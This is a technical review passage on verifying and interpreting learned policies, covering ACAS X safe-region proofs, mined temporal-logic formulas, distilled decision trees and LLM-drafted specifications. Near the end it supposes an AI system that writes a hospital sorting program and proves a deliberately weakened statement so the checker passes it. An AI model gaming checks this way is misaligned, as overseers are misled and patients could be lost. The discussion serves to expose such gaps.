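Testing covers only some encounters, so the FAA also paid for a formal analysis during development. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues wrote their own definition of safe advice and compared the policy's table with it, rather than trying to describe the policy itself in logic.

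For each advisory, they defined a safe region, the set of situations in which following that advisory prevents a near collision. For a climb, let r be the horizontal distance in feet and v the speed at which it shrinks. Let height(t) be how far above the other aircraft the pilot will be after t seconds if she does the minimum that the advisory requires. The situation is in the safe region if:

for every t ≥ 0, |r − v × t| > 500 ∨ height(t) > 100

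At every moment, the two aircraft must be more than 500 feet apart horizontally, or the climbing aircraft must be more than 100 feet above the other. Unlike the robot specifications in the STL experiments, this rule includes the distances that matter, so a pilot could judge it fairly easily.

The formula is awkward to check billions of times because it refers to every future moment. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived a longer version that needs only arithmetic on the current state, and used a theorem prover to prove the two equivalent. This lets people review the short version while a computer uses the long one. They also proved that a pilot who always follows advice from the safe regions will avoid a near collision.

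The proof assumes that sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, and that the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The researchers considered these assumptions a reasonable starting point because most aircraft fly straight most of the time.

They compared the safe regions with all 648,591,384,375 grid points that the table covers, except for one recently added type of advisory:

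| Assumed delay before the pilot responds | Advice was safe, or no advice would have been | A safe alternative existed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| None | 97.6% | 2.4% |

The first column of results includes situations in which no advice could have guaranteed safety, so the 97.7% figure is not the share of points at which the advice was safe. The last column represents more than 15 billion points in each analysis.

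In one of these, a pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet above her, descending at the same rate, and will pass her in about 22 seconds. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude well before they met. But the table advises her not to climb, so she levels off and the other aircraft descends almost exactly to her altitude. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the ACAS X team then began to improve. The danger is obvious from the trace, as with the contradiction that a model checker found in TCAS II.

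Many of the other disagreements were probably harmless, because the analysis assumed that each advisory would last forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. The analysis also ignored the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight. The researchers had to sort the disagreements into categories because there were billions of them, too many to read individually.

The comparison also checked only the grid points. ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points to choose an action between them, so an action can be best there without being best at any of the surrounding points. To reduce such gaps, the researchers discussed building the safe regions into ACAS X, for example as a final check that replaces unsafe advice. A person could then review a short rule that limits the policy, even if the policy remained unreadable.

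### Describing near collisions in temporal logic

*Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) used temporal logic to describe how a prototype of ACAS X failed. The data came from 10,000 simulated encounters, 863 of which ended in a near collision. Each encounter was a 50-second record of 77 facts and measurements, such as vertical speed and whether the pilot was following an advisory.

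Their program builds a decision tree in which each branch asks a question in a simple version of LTL. It searches for questions that separate near collisions from other encounters, and favours short ones. Every path through the tree then describes a group of encounters. With words for the variables, one path in their introductory example is:

¬F(advisory ∧ responding) ∧ ¬F(advisory ∧ vertical_rate < 2)

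The formula is satisfied if no advisory is ever active while the pilot is responding or the vertical rate is below 2. An encounter with no advisory therefore satisfies it, although the formula may suggest a pilot who ignores an advisory. The program can translate formulas into English, but this case would be just as easy to miss in the translation.

The tree for ACAS X had six groups of near collisions. Lee and colleagues explain three of them:

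- One aircraft moves sharply towards the other a few seconds before they pass, too late for any reasonable system to help.
- The aircraft cross in altitude without an advisory, then turn back towards each other vertically.
- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to an advisory, so her response brings them closer together.

An engineer could use these descriptions. The first group needs no change to the policy, while the third gives a reason to check whether the advice came at the wrong time. However, the researchers, who knew ACAS X well, explained the groups in ordinary prose beside plots of the flights. Their explanations do not show that another expert could have worked out the same thing from the formulas.

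The trees classified about 96% of encounters correctly, but a program that never predicted a near collision would have scored 91%. Lee and colleagues measured interpretability by counting the symbols in each rule, about five on average, and did not test the rules on readers. They report that the results helped the ACAS X team understand the near collisions and "were used to inform the development", which is some evidence of practical value, but they do not describe a change that came from reading a formula. The groups also come from one set of simulated encounters, so they cannot show which other situations the policy would handle badly.

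### Neural networks for ACAS Xu

The tables for ACAS Xu take up several gigabytes, too much for many drones. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate an early version of the tables in about a thousandth of the space. Unlike the original tables, these networks are learned policies, because they were trained on examples of the tables' scores. The best-known set contains 45 networks.

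Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties by hand and used Reluplex, their tool for proving facts about neural networks, to prove them for some of the 45 networks. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. They say this work helped start the field of neural network verification.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". A sensible turn now does not guarantee that the aircraft will still be apart in 20 seconds. They instead calculated every position the aircraft could reach while following a network's advice. This proved that two simplified systems, inspired by ACAS X, would prevent near collisions as long as the aircraft did not turn or accelerate too sharply. When they relaxed these limits enough, the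 guarantee no longer held.

Later results raise doubts about both the original networks and the properties. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where no manoeuvre was necessary, but in only 57% to 70% of those where one was. Most states need no manoeuvre, so average agreement could be high despite this problem.

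Boniol and colleagues then converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables, and each takes up less than 3 megabytes instead of 944. A small diagram is easy to follow, but one of theirs had 483,638 nodes even after the software had simplified it, which is far too many for a person to read.

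A computer can search such a diagram for every violation of a property. Four of the ten Reluplex properties failed on at least one of the tables, and the counterexamples were genuine. So researchers had proved properties of some networks that did not hold for the system those networks were supposed to imitate. Either the tables give bad advice in those states or the properties are wrong, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which.

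They also wrote their own property, under which the system should advise no manoeuvre if another aircraft approaches from behind at a lower speed. All five tables satisfy it. But the exact version covers only aircraft within about half a degree of directly behind, on one side, and flying in almost the same direction. An aircraft there that is no faster cannot catch up, so it is not approaching. Someone who read only the English sentence would think the computer had checked a much wider and more dangerous range of situations.

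## Specifications learned from behaviour or drafted by language models

Lee and colleagues described near collisions with formulas produced by specification mining, in which a program infers a formula from example traces. Other programs turn a trained neural network into a decision tree, and language models draft formulas from requests in English. Readers may wonder why the resulting formula or tree contains a particular number or clause when there may be no reason for it.

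### Mining a formula from labelled traces

*Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees* (Bombara and Belta, 2021) describes a program that learns formulas from traces with one of two labels, such as "normal" and "faulty". The program has a short list of templates, including G[a,b](x > c), which means that a measurement x stays above a threshold c throughout the time window [a,b]. For each template and measurement, the program searches for the window and threshold that best separate the two groups. It splits the traces into those that satisfy the best formula and those that violate it, then repeats the search on each part, stopping when nearly all the traces in a part have the same label.

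Here are six invented traces of the gap between a self-driving car and the car in front, in metres:

| Trace | Label | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | 12 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | Acceptable | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| 3 | Acceptable | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 4 | Unacceptable | 12 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| 5 | Unacceptable | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
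| 6 | Unacceptable | 14 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Suppose the program tries the template G[0,4](gap > c). One of the scores that Bombara and Belta use assumes that every trace in a group gets the group's most common label:

gain = share of traces mislabelled before the split − share mislabelled after it

Before the split, half the traces have each label, so the program would mislabel three of the six. The gain then depends on the threshold:

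| Threshold c | Traces that satisfy the formula | Mislabelled after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Trace 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | None | 0.50 |
| 6.37 | 1, 2, 3 | None | 0.50 |
| 7.9 | 1, 2, 3 | None | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | Traces 1 and 3 | 0.17 |

Every threshold from 5 metres to just under 8 gets a perfect score, so the program might print G[0,4](gap > 6.37). The 6.37 depends only on which six traces were in the sample and where the search happened to stop, but a reader could reasonably look for a rule or a driving habit behind it.

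The time window is just as arbitrary. G[1,2](gap > 6.37) also sorts all six traces correctly, but a car that keeps a ten-metre gap for the first two seconds and hits the car in front at four seconds would satisfy the formula.

If one split is not enough, the program combines several. Suppose the first test is φ1, and the program then applies φ2 to the traces that satisfy φ1 and φ3 to the rest. If the acceptable traces are those that fail φ2 or pass φ3, the formula is:

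(φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3)

This has the same nested structure that the TCAS II reviewers found impossible to review, and it grows with every split. Liang, Cardona and colleagues say in *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) that existing algorithms often produce verbose and complex formulas. Their program chooses all the tests together to classify as many traces as possible with as few tests as possible. Bombara and Belta instead prune the finished tree, which also helps keep it from fitting noise in the traces.

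The templates also limit what a program can discover. Bombara and Belta's templates compare one measurement with a fixed number. For example, drivers often learn to stay two seconds behind the car in front, so the right gap depends on speed. No single template can express gap > 2 × speed, so the program would have to approximate it with several fixed thresholds. A user could add the right template or measurement, but only if they already suspected that speed mattered.

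### Why many formulas fit the same examples

Some formula always fits every example, provided no trace is labelled both good and bad. As Neider and Roy (2025) explain in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a program could build one by listing the points at which each good trace differs from each bad one. Such a formula would be long and little help in judging new traces, so most methods for mining LTL look for the smallest formula that fits. Smaller formulas are easier to read, but the smallest one may not be the rule that people had in mind.

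Bad examples can also be hard to collect, because recording them could mean letting a self-driving car hit pedestrians. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that with good examples alone, the smallest formula is "true", which permits everything. They therefore limit the formula's size and look for one that fits the examples, such that no stricter formula within the limit also fits them. The same idea applied to the three acceptable car traces would give a rule requiring a gap of at least 8 metres. It would forbid 7.9 metres only because no example had gone that low.

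Recorded traces may contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) describes a program that considers slightly altered versions of each trace. If a trace records two true-or-false facts over two steps and at most one value is wrong, there are five possible versions, including the original. The formula has to fit at least one of them. This is sensible when sensors are unreliable, but a reviewer checking which behaviour supports the formula may find that it fits an altered version instead of the recorded trace.

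### Distilling a policy into a tree or program

Specification mining usually starts from whole traces, whereas policy distillation starts from a trained policy and produces a simpler one that imitates its individual decisions. In the simplest method, a program runs the original neural network, records each state and the action the network chooses there, and fits a decision tree to the records.

A tree trained this way can make a small mistake that takes it into a state the network never visited, where it has no example to follow. DAgger reduces this problem by letting the tree control the system, recording what the network would have done in each state, adding these records to the data and fitting a new tree. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that DAgger worked better than simple copying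 on control problems and simulated robots. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses DAgger to produce a tree from which a language model can explain the policy in English.

The result can be a short program instead of a tree. Kohler and colleagues print one for a standard problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill. At each step the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

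- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- coast: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5. If it is moving right at 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. Pushing the car the way it is already going builds up enough speed to escape. Anyone with a calculator can use the nine numbers to find the next action, but the strategy becomes clear only after trying a few values.

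### Measuring faithfulness

The usual measure of a distilled policy's faithfulness is action agreement:

agreement = states where both policies choose the same action ÷ all states tested

Another common measure is the reward that each policy earns in the task. The two can point in opposite directions, as Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found in *ReShap*. They distilled a network that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft:

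| Imitation | Agreement with the network | Reward, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum for each action | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure, which makes sense for choosing a policy to replace the network. Reward is less useful to someone who wants to understand the network, because a policy that earns twice the network's reward is a poor description of it.

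High agreement can also mean very little. One of their networks for the video game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf agreed with it perfectly. More often, most states are easy and the disagreements occur in the difficult ones, as with the neural networks for ACAS Xu.

Small rates of disagreement add up over a run. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled neural network policies for a team of five simulated drones into decision trees and reported 97.9% agreement between the trees and the networks. Runs last up to 200 steps. If disagreements were independent, a drone's tree and network would have about a 1.4% chance (0.979²⁰⁰) of agreeing throughout a 200-step run.

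Farooq and Iqbal found that the disagreements cluster, with 68% in crowded areas and only 7% where another drone was within two cells. The 7% figure is reassuring about collisions, but the overall agreement figure could not have shown where the disagreements occurred.

Trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks 78.2% of the time, and this rose to 97.9% after the researchers added features such as the distance to the nearest target. Familiar concepts like these had helped readers of the TCAS II specification, and here they also made the description more accurate.

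### Trees that are too large to read

A distilled tree may be far too large for a person to review, even if it is called interpretable. The drone trees have about 1,800 decision nodes each. Farooq and Iqbal intend them mainly for a model checker, and suggest that human auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. These extracts could show an auditor how a known danger arises, but not the rest of the policy.

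Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks the trees earned almost as much reward as the original networks, but on two simulated robots they did much worse:

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Make a two-legged "cheetah" run | 8,898 | 5,023 |
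| Make a two-legged robot walk | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees and tested the smaller versions. For the pole, six leaves were enough. For one version of the spacecraft task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned 89.8% of the network's reward, one with 126 leaves earned 62.1%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78.4%. Results varied so much between runs that the 32-leaf tree's advantage over the 126-leaf tree may be due to chance. They use the number of leaves as a measure of interpretability, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to understand and that user studies are still needed.

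Readers may also see a different tree from the one the researchers measured. Qian and colleagues print their trees to a depth of three, which allows at most eight leaves, but report the agreement and reward of the full trees. Readers therefore don't know how faithful the printed trees are.

### What people understand about distilled policies

Few studies of distilled policies involve human readers. Kohler and colleagues criticise researchers who claim interpretability without trying to evaluate it. They propose measuring the time a policy takes to compute an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. These proxies are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but neither measures whether a reader would notice a dangerous rule.

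Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people. Each saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man with a decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) had used the same task with 30 people trained in this kind of machine learning. The task tests whether people can follow one path through a tree, which a computer can do instantly, but not whether they can judge the policy.

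It is also unclear which tree the participants' answers are about. Qian and colleagues say they based the questions on the tree for one particular network. In their worked example, that tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less, but the questions list features 2, 4 and 12, mostly with values in the thousands.

Even a correct answer would reveal little about the game, because these features are numbers that a neural network extracted from the screen. Nobody knows whether feature 13 concerns a ghost, a wall or something else. The researchers asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain one decision in English. Its explanation was that feature 13 was above its threshold and two other features were below theirs. This is easy to read, but readers still cannot tell what the features mean. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their spacecraft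 trees are more informative because they use quantities such as vertical speed.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used harder questions, but tested summaries of policies instead of distilled trees. Twenty people had to say which robots could complete a task, which were most likely to, and in what order tasks had to happen. They answered more questions correctly with summaries that showed how the robots cooperated than with separate graphs they had to compare. Questions about what can or must happen are closer to what a safety reviewer needs to know than questions about the next action.

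### Choosing between formulas by labelling traces

In the car example, the program could reduce the uncertainty by showing someone a trace with a smallest gap of 6.5 metres and asking whether it was acceptable. A "yes" would leave thresholds from 5 to 6.5, and a "no" would leave 6.5 to 8. Each further question could halve the range. Eventually the person might have no real opinion, and the program would be recording guesses.

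Roy and Huang use questions like this to choose between LTL formulas. In one of their examples, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. At one stage the program is comparing two candidates:

- G(pickup ⇒ F X deliver): every pickup has a delivery some time later.
- G(pickup ⇒ X(¬pickup U deliver)): every pickup has a delivery later, with no other pickup in between.

The two candidate formulas differ on the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver", which only the first permits. Without needing to read either formula, the user says that the robot may not collect two objects before delivering anything, which rules out the first. The program reached the intended formula after 16 labels.

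When two formulas agree on every possible trace, the program drops one without requesting a label. Larger formulas need more labels. The average was 10.6 for the smallest targets, including ten initial examples, and 20.9 for the largest, where there were up to 5.1 million candidates.

A wrong label makes the program permanently discard the right formula, so it cannot recover. If a user labelled each trace correctly 95% of the time and made mistakes independently, the chance of 16 correct labels in a row would be about 44%. Roy and Huang leave experiments with people and unreliable labels to future work.

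Their results also show that random testing is a weak substitute for well-chosen questions. To save time, one version of their method compared the current formula with only three rivals per round. In simulated environments such as an office and a taxi service, it ended with the wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. The researchers then tested the wrong formulas on random traces, and 60 traces exposed the mistake in only three of those 135 runs.

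If a formula passes P random tests, the researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most ln(20)/P, or about 5% for 60 tests. The wrong formulas that escaped detection were well within this limit, misjudging at most about 0.2% of random runs. But a low average error rate offers little assurance if the misjudged runs are the dangerous ones.

### Writing the specification first

People can also write the requirements first and then use them to train, verify or monitor a learned policy, without having to understand the policy itself. Engineers used ACAS X's safe regions this way, and Farooq and Iqbal did something similar with their drones.

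They wrote 18 requirements in a temporal logic with probabilities. A model checker cannot easily handle several communicating neural networks, so they checked a model built from the distilled trees, then ran the original networks in simulation for comparison. The tree model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five about safety. Some of the results were:

| Requirement | Required probability | Tree model | Original networks |
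|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All drones keep their minimum separation | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The close match for safety is encouraging, but it comes from simulation and is not a proof about the networks. Farooq and Iqbal prove that, in general, the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. Here that limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that this is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1.

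The collision figure involves another approximation. The model checker examines two drones at a time, and the researchers add up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(collision) over all pairs

This is valid if the probability for each pair is right, but the researchers estimated how the other drones behave from 1,000 simulated runs. The sum for seven drones is 0.41%. The researchers calculate that errors in the estimates could add at most 1.68 percentage points, which would bring the total to about 2.1%, although they say it would still be well below 1%.

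The requirements need as much scrutiny as the calculations. Farooq and Iqbal define a collision as two drones in the same cell of a grid. If two neighbouring drones swapped places in one step, they would never share a cell, so this would not count. The separate requirement on minimum separation might catch it. Another requirement concerns whether the team learns about a target that one drone has found. As printed, the formula inside the probability is:

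F(found ⇒ F team_aware)

The first F should almost certainly be a G. At the start of a run, no drone has found a target, so "found ⇒ F team_aware" is automatically true. That one moment satisfies the whole formula, so a model checker would correctly report success even if no drone ever told the others anything.

A further weakness of training against a specification is that it usually turns requirements into a score. Farooq and Iqbal trained the drones with ordinary rewards: 10 points for each of three targets, 100 for capturing all three, and −1 for each collision. A team that captured all three targets with 20 collisions would score about 108 or more, while a team that captured two without a collision would score at most 20. Training on an STL formula's robustness, as Liu and colleagues do, ties the score more closely to the formula, but a network can still learn to satisfy the formula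 in a way nobody wanted.

A runtime monitor checks the real system instead of a model, so it avoids the question of whether a tree is faithful. Farooq and Iqbal recommend using one alongside verification, particularly because their results assume that the drones start in random positions. But a monitor may warn too late. Under the earlier formula G[0,60] F[0,3] (gap ≥ 6), a car may let the gap fall below six metres for almost three seconds. The monitor cannot report a violation until those three seconds have passed, and the car may have crashed by then. To prevent the crash, a separate controller would have to predict it and intervene.

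### Specifications drafted by language models

A language model can save people from writing formulas, but they still have to find its mistakes. Suppose a factory manager asks for this rule: "When the alarm sounds, the robot must stop within three seconds and stay stopped until someone resets it." A language model might plausibly produce any of these drafts:

| Draft | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
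| G(alarm ⇒ F[0,3] stopped) | Too weak | The robot stops for a second and starts again without a reset. The draft permits this. |
| G(alarm ⇒ F[0,3] G stopped) | Too strict | Someone resets the robot and it goes back to work. The draft forbids this. |
| G((alarm ∧ reset) ⇒ F[0,3] stopped) | Vacuous if the alarm and reset never coincide | The robot ignores every alarm. The draft permits this. |

All three drafts are valid formulas that contain the right words. They illustrate the difference between syntax and semantics described in the title of *Syntax is easy, semantics is hard*, a 2026 evaluation by Danso, Hasan and colleagues of language models that translate English into LTL.

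Users can look for such mistakes with back-translation, which turns the first draft into "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is stopped at some moment in the next three seconds". A careful manager might notice that "stay stopped" is missing. The example in the table makes the problem more obvious, but a person or program has to find that example first. A computer can detect the vacuous draft by replacing its conclusion with "false" and checking the formula again. If the system still satisfies the formula, the condition never arises and the rule restricts nothing.

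These checks are weaker if the same language model does all of them. A model that takes "stop" to mean a brief pause may write that into the first draft, describe the draft in English as "the robot stops" and generate tests that a brief pause would pass. Ye and Yin partly avoid this by using ordinary software for the back-translation. But neither their study nor the review of Claude's draft railway rules shows how many wrong formulas people would approve.

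Roy and Huang's experiments indicate how much damage an undetected error can do. Users of their program label traces and can also state part of the requirement in English, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Roy and Huang suggest that a language model could translate this into a formula, but they supplied the translations themselves rather than testing a model. When they deliberately used wrong formulas to narrow the search, the program found the intended specification in 58 of 100 runs, compared with all 100 without hints. Vaguer hints that only changed the order of comparisons did no harm even when they were wrong. A model's draft is therefore safer for deciding which questions to ask first than for ruling out alternatives.

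None of these methods finds a requirement that the manager forgot to mention. For example, stopping may be wrong if the robot is holding a heavy part above someone's head when the alarm sounds.

### Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

AI systems can also write proofs that a program satisfies its specification. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so people can trust the proof without reading it, even if an AI wrote it. This saves a lot of reading. In AWS's work on Cedar, the proof about the validator was almost nine times as long as the model it concerned. But people still have to read the statement being proved and the definitions it uses.

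Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts waiting patients by urgency. An AI system writes the program and proves:

for every list p, ordered(sort(p))

Here "ordered" means that no patient comes before a more urgent one. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list contains nobody in the wrong place. The proof would be correct and the program would lose every patient. The statement also has to require that the same patients appear in the result:

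for every list p, ordered(sort(p)) ∧ same_patients(p, sort(p))

Definitions can hide mistakes too. If the hospital gives its most urgent patients the number 1 and the definition of "ordered" puts the highest numbers first, the program will put the least urgent patients at the top. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, as in the fully proven parser that Leuschel described.

An AI system that writes the program, the statement and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weaker statement. The checker would accept the result because it has no record of what the hospital wanted. A programmer might notice that the first statement allows an empty list. A nurse is more likely to ask about two equally urgent patients, one of whom has been waiting for three hours. The second statement allows the program to put them in either order.
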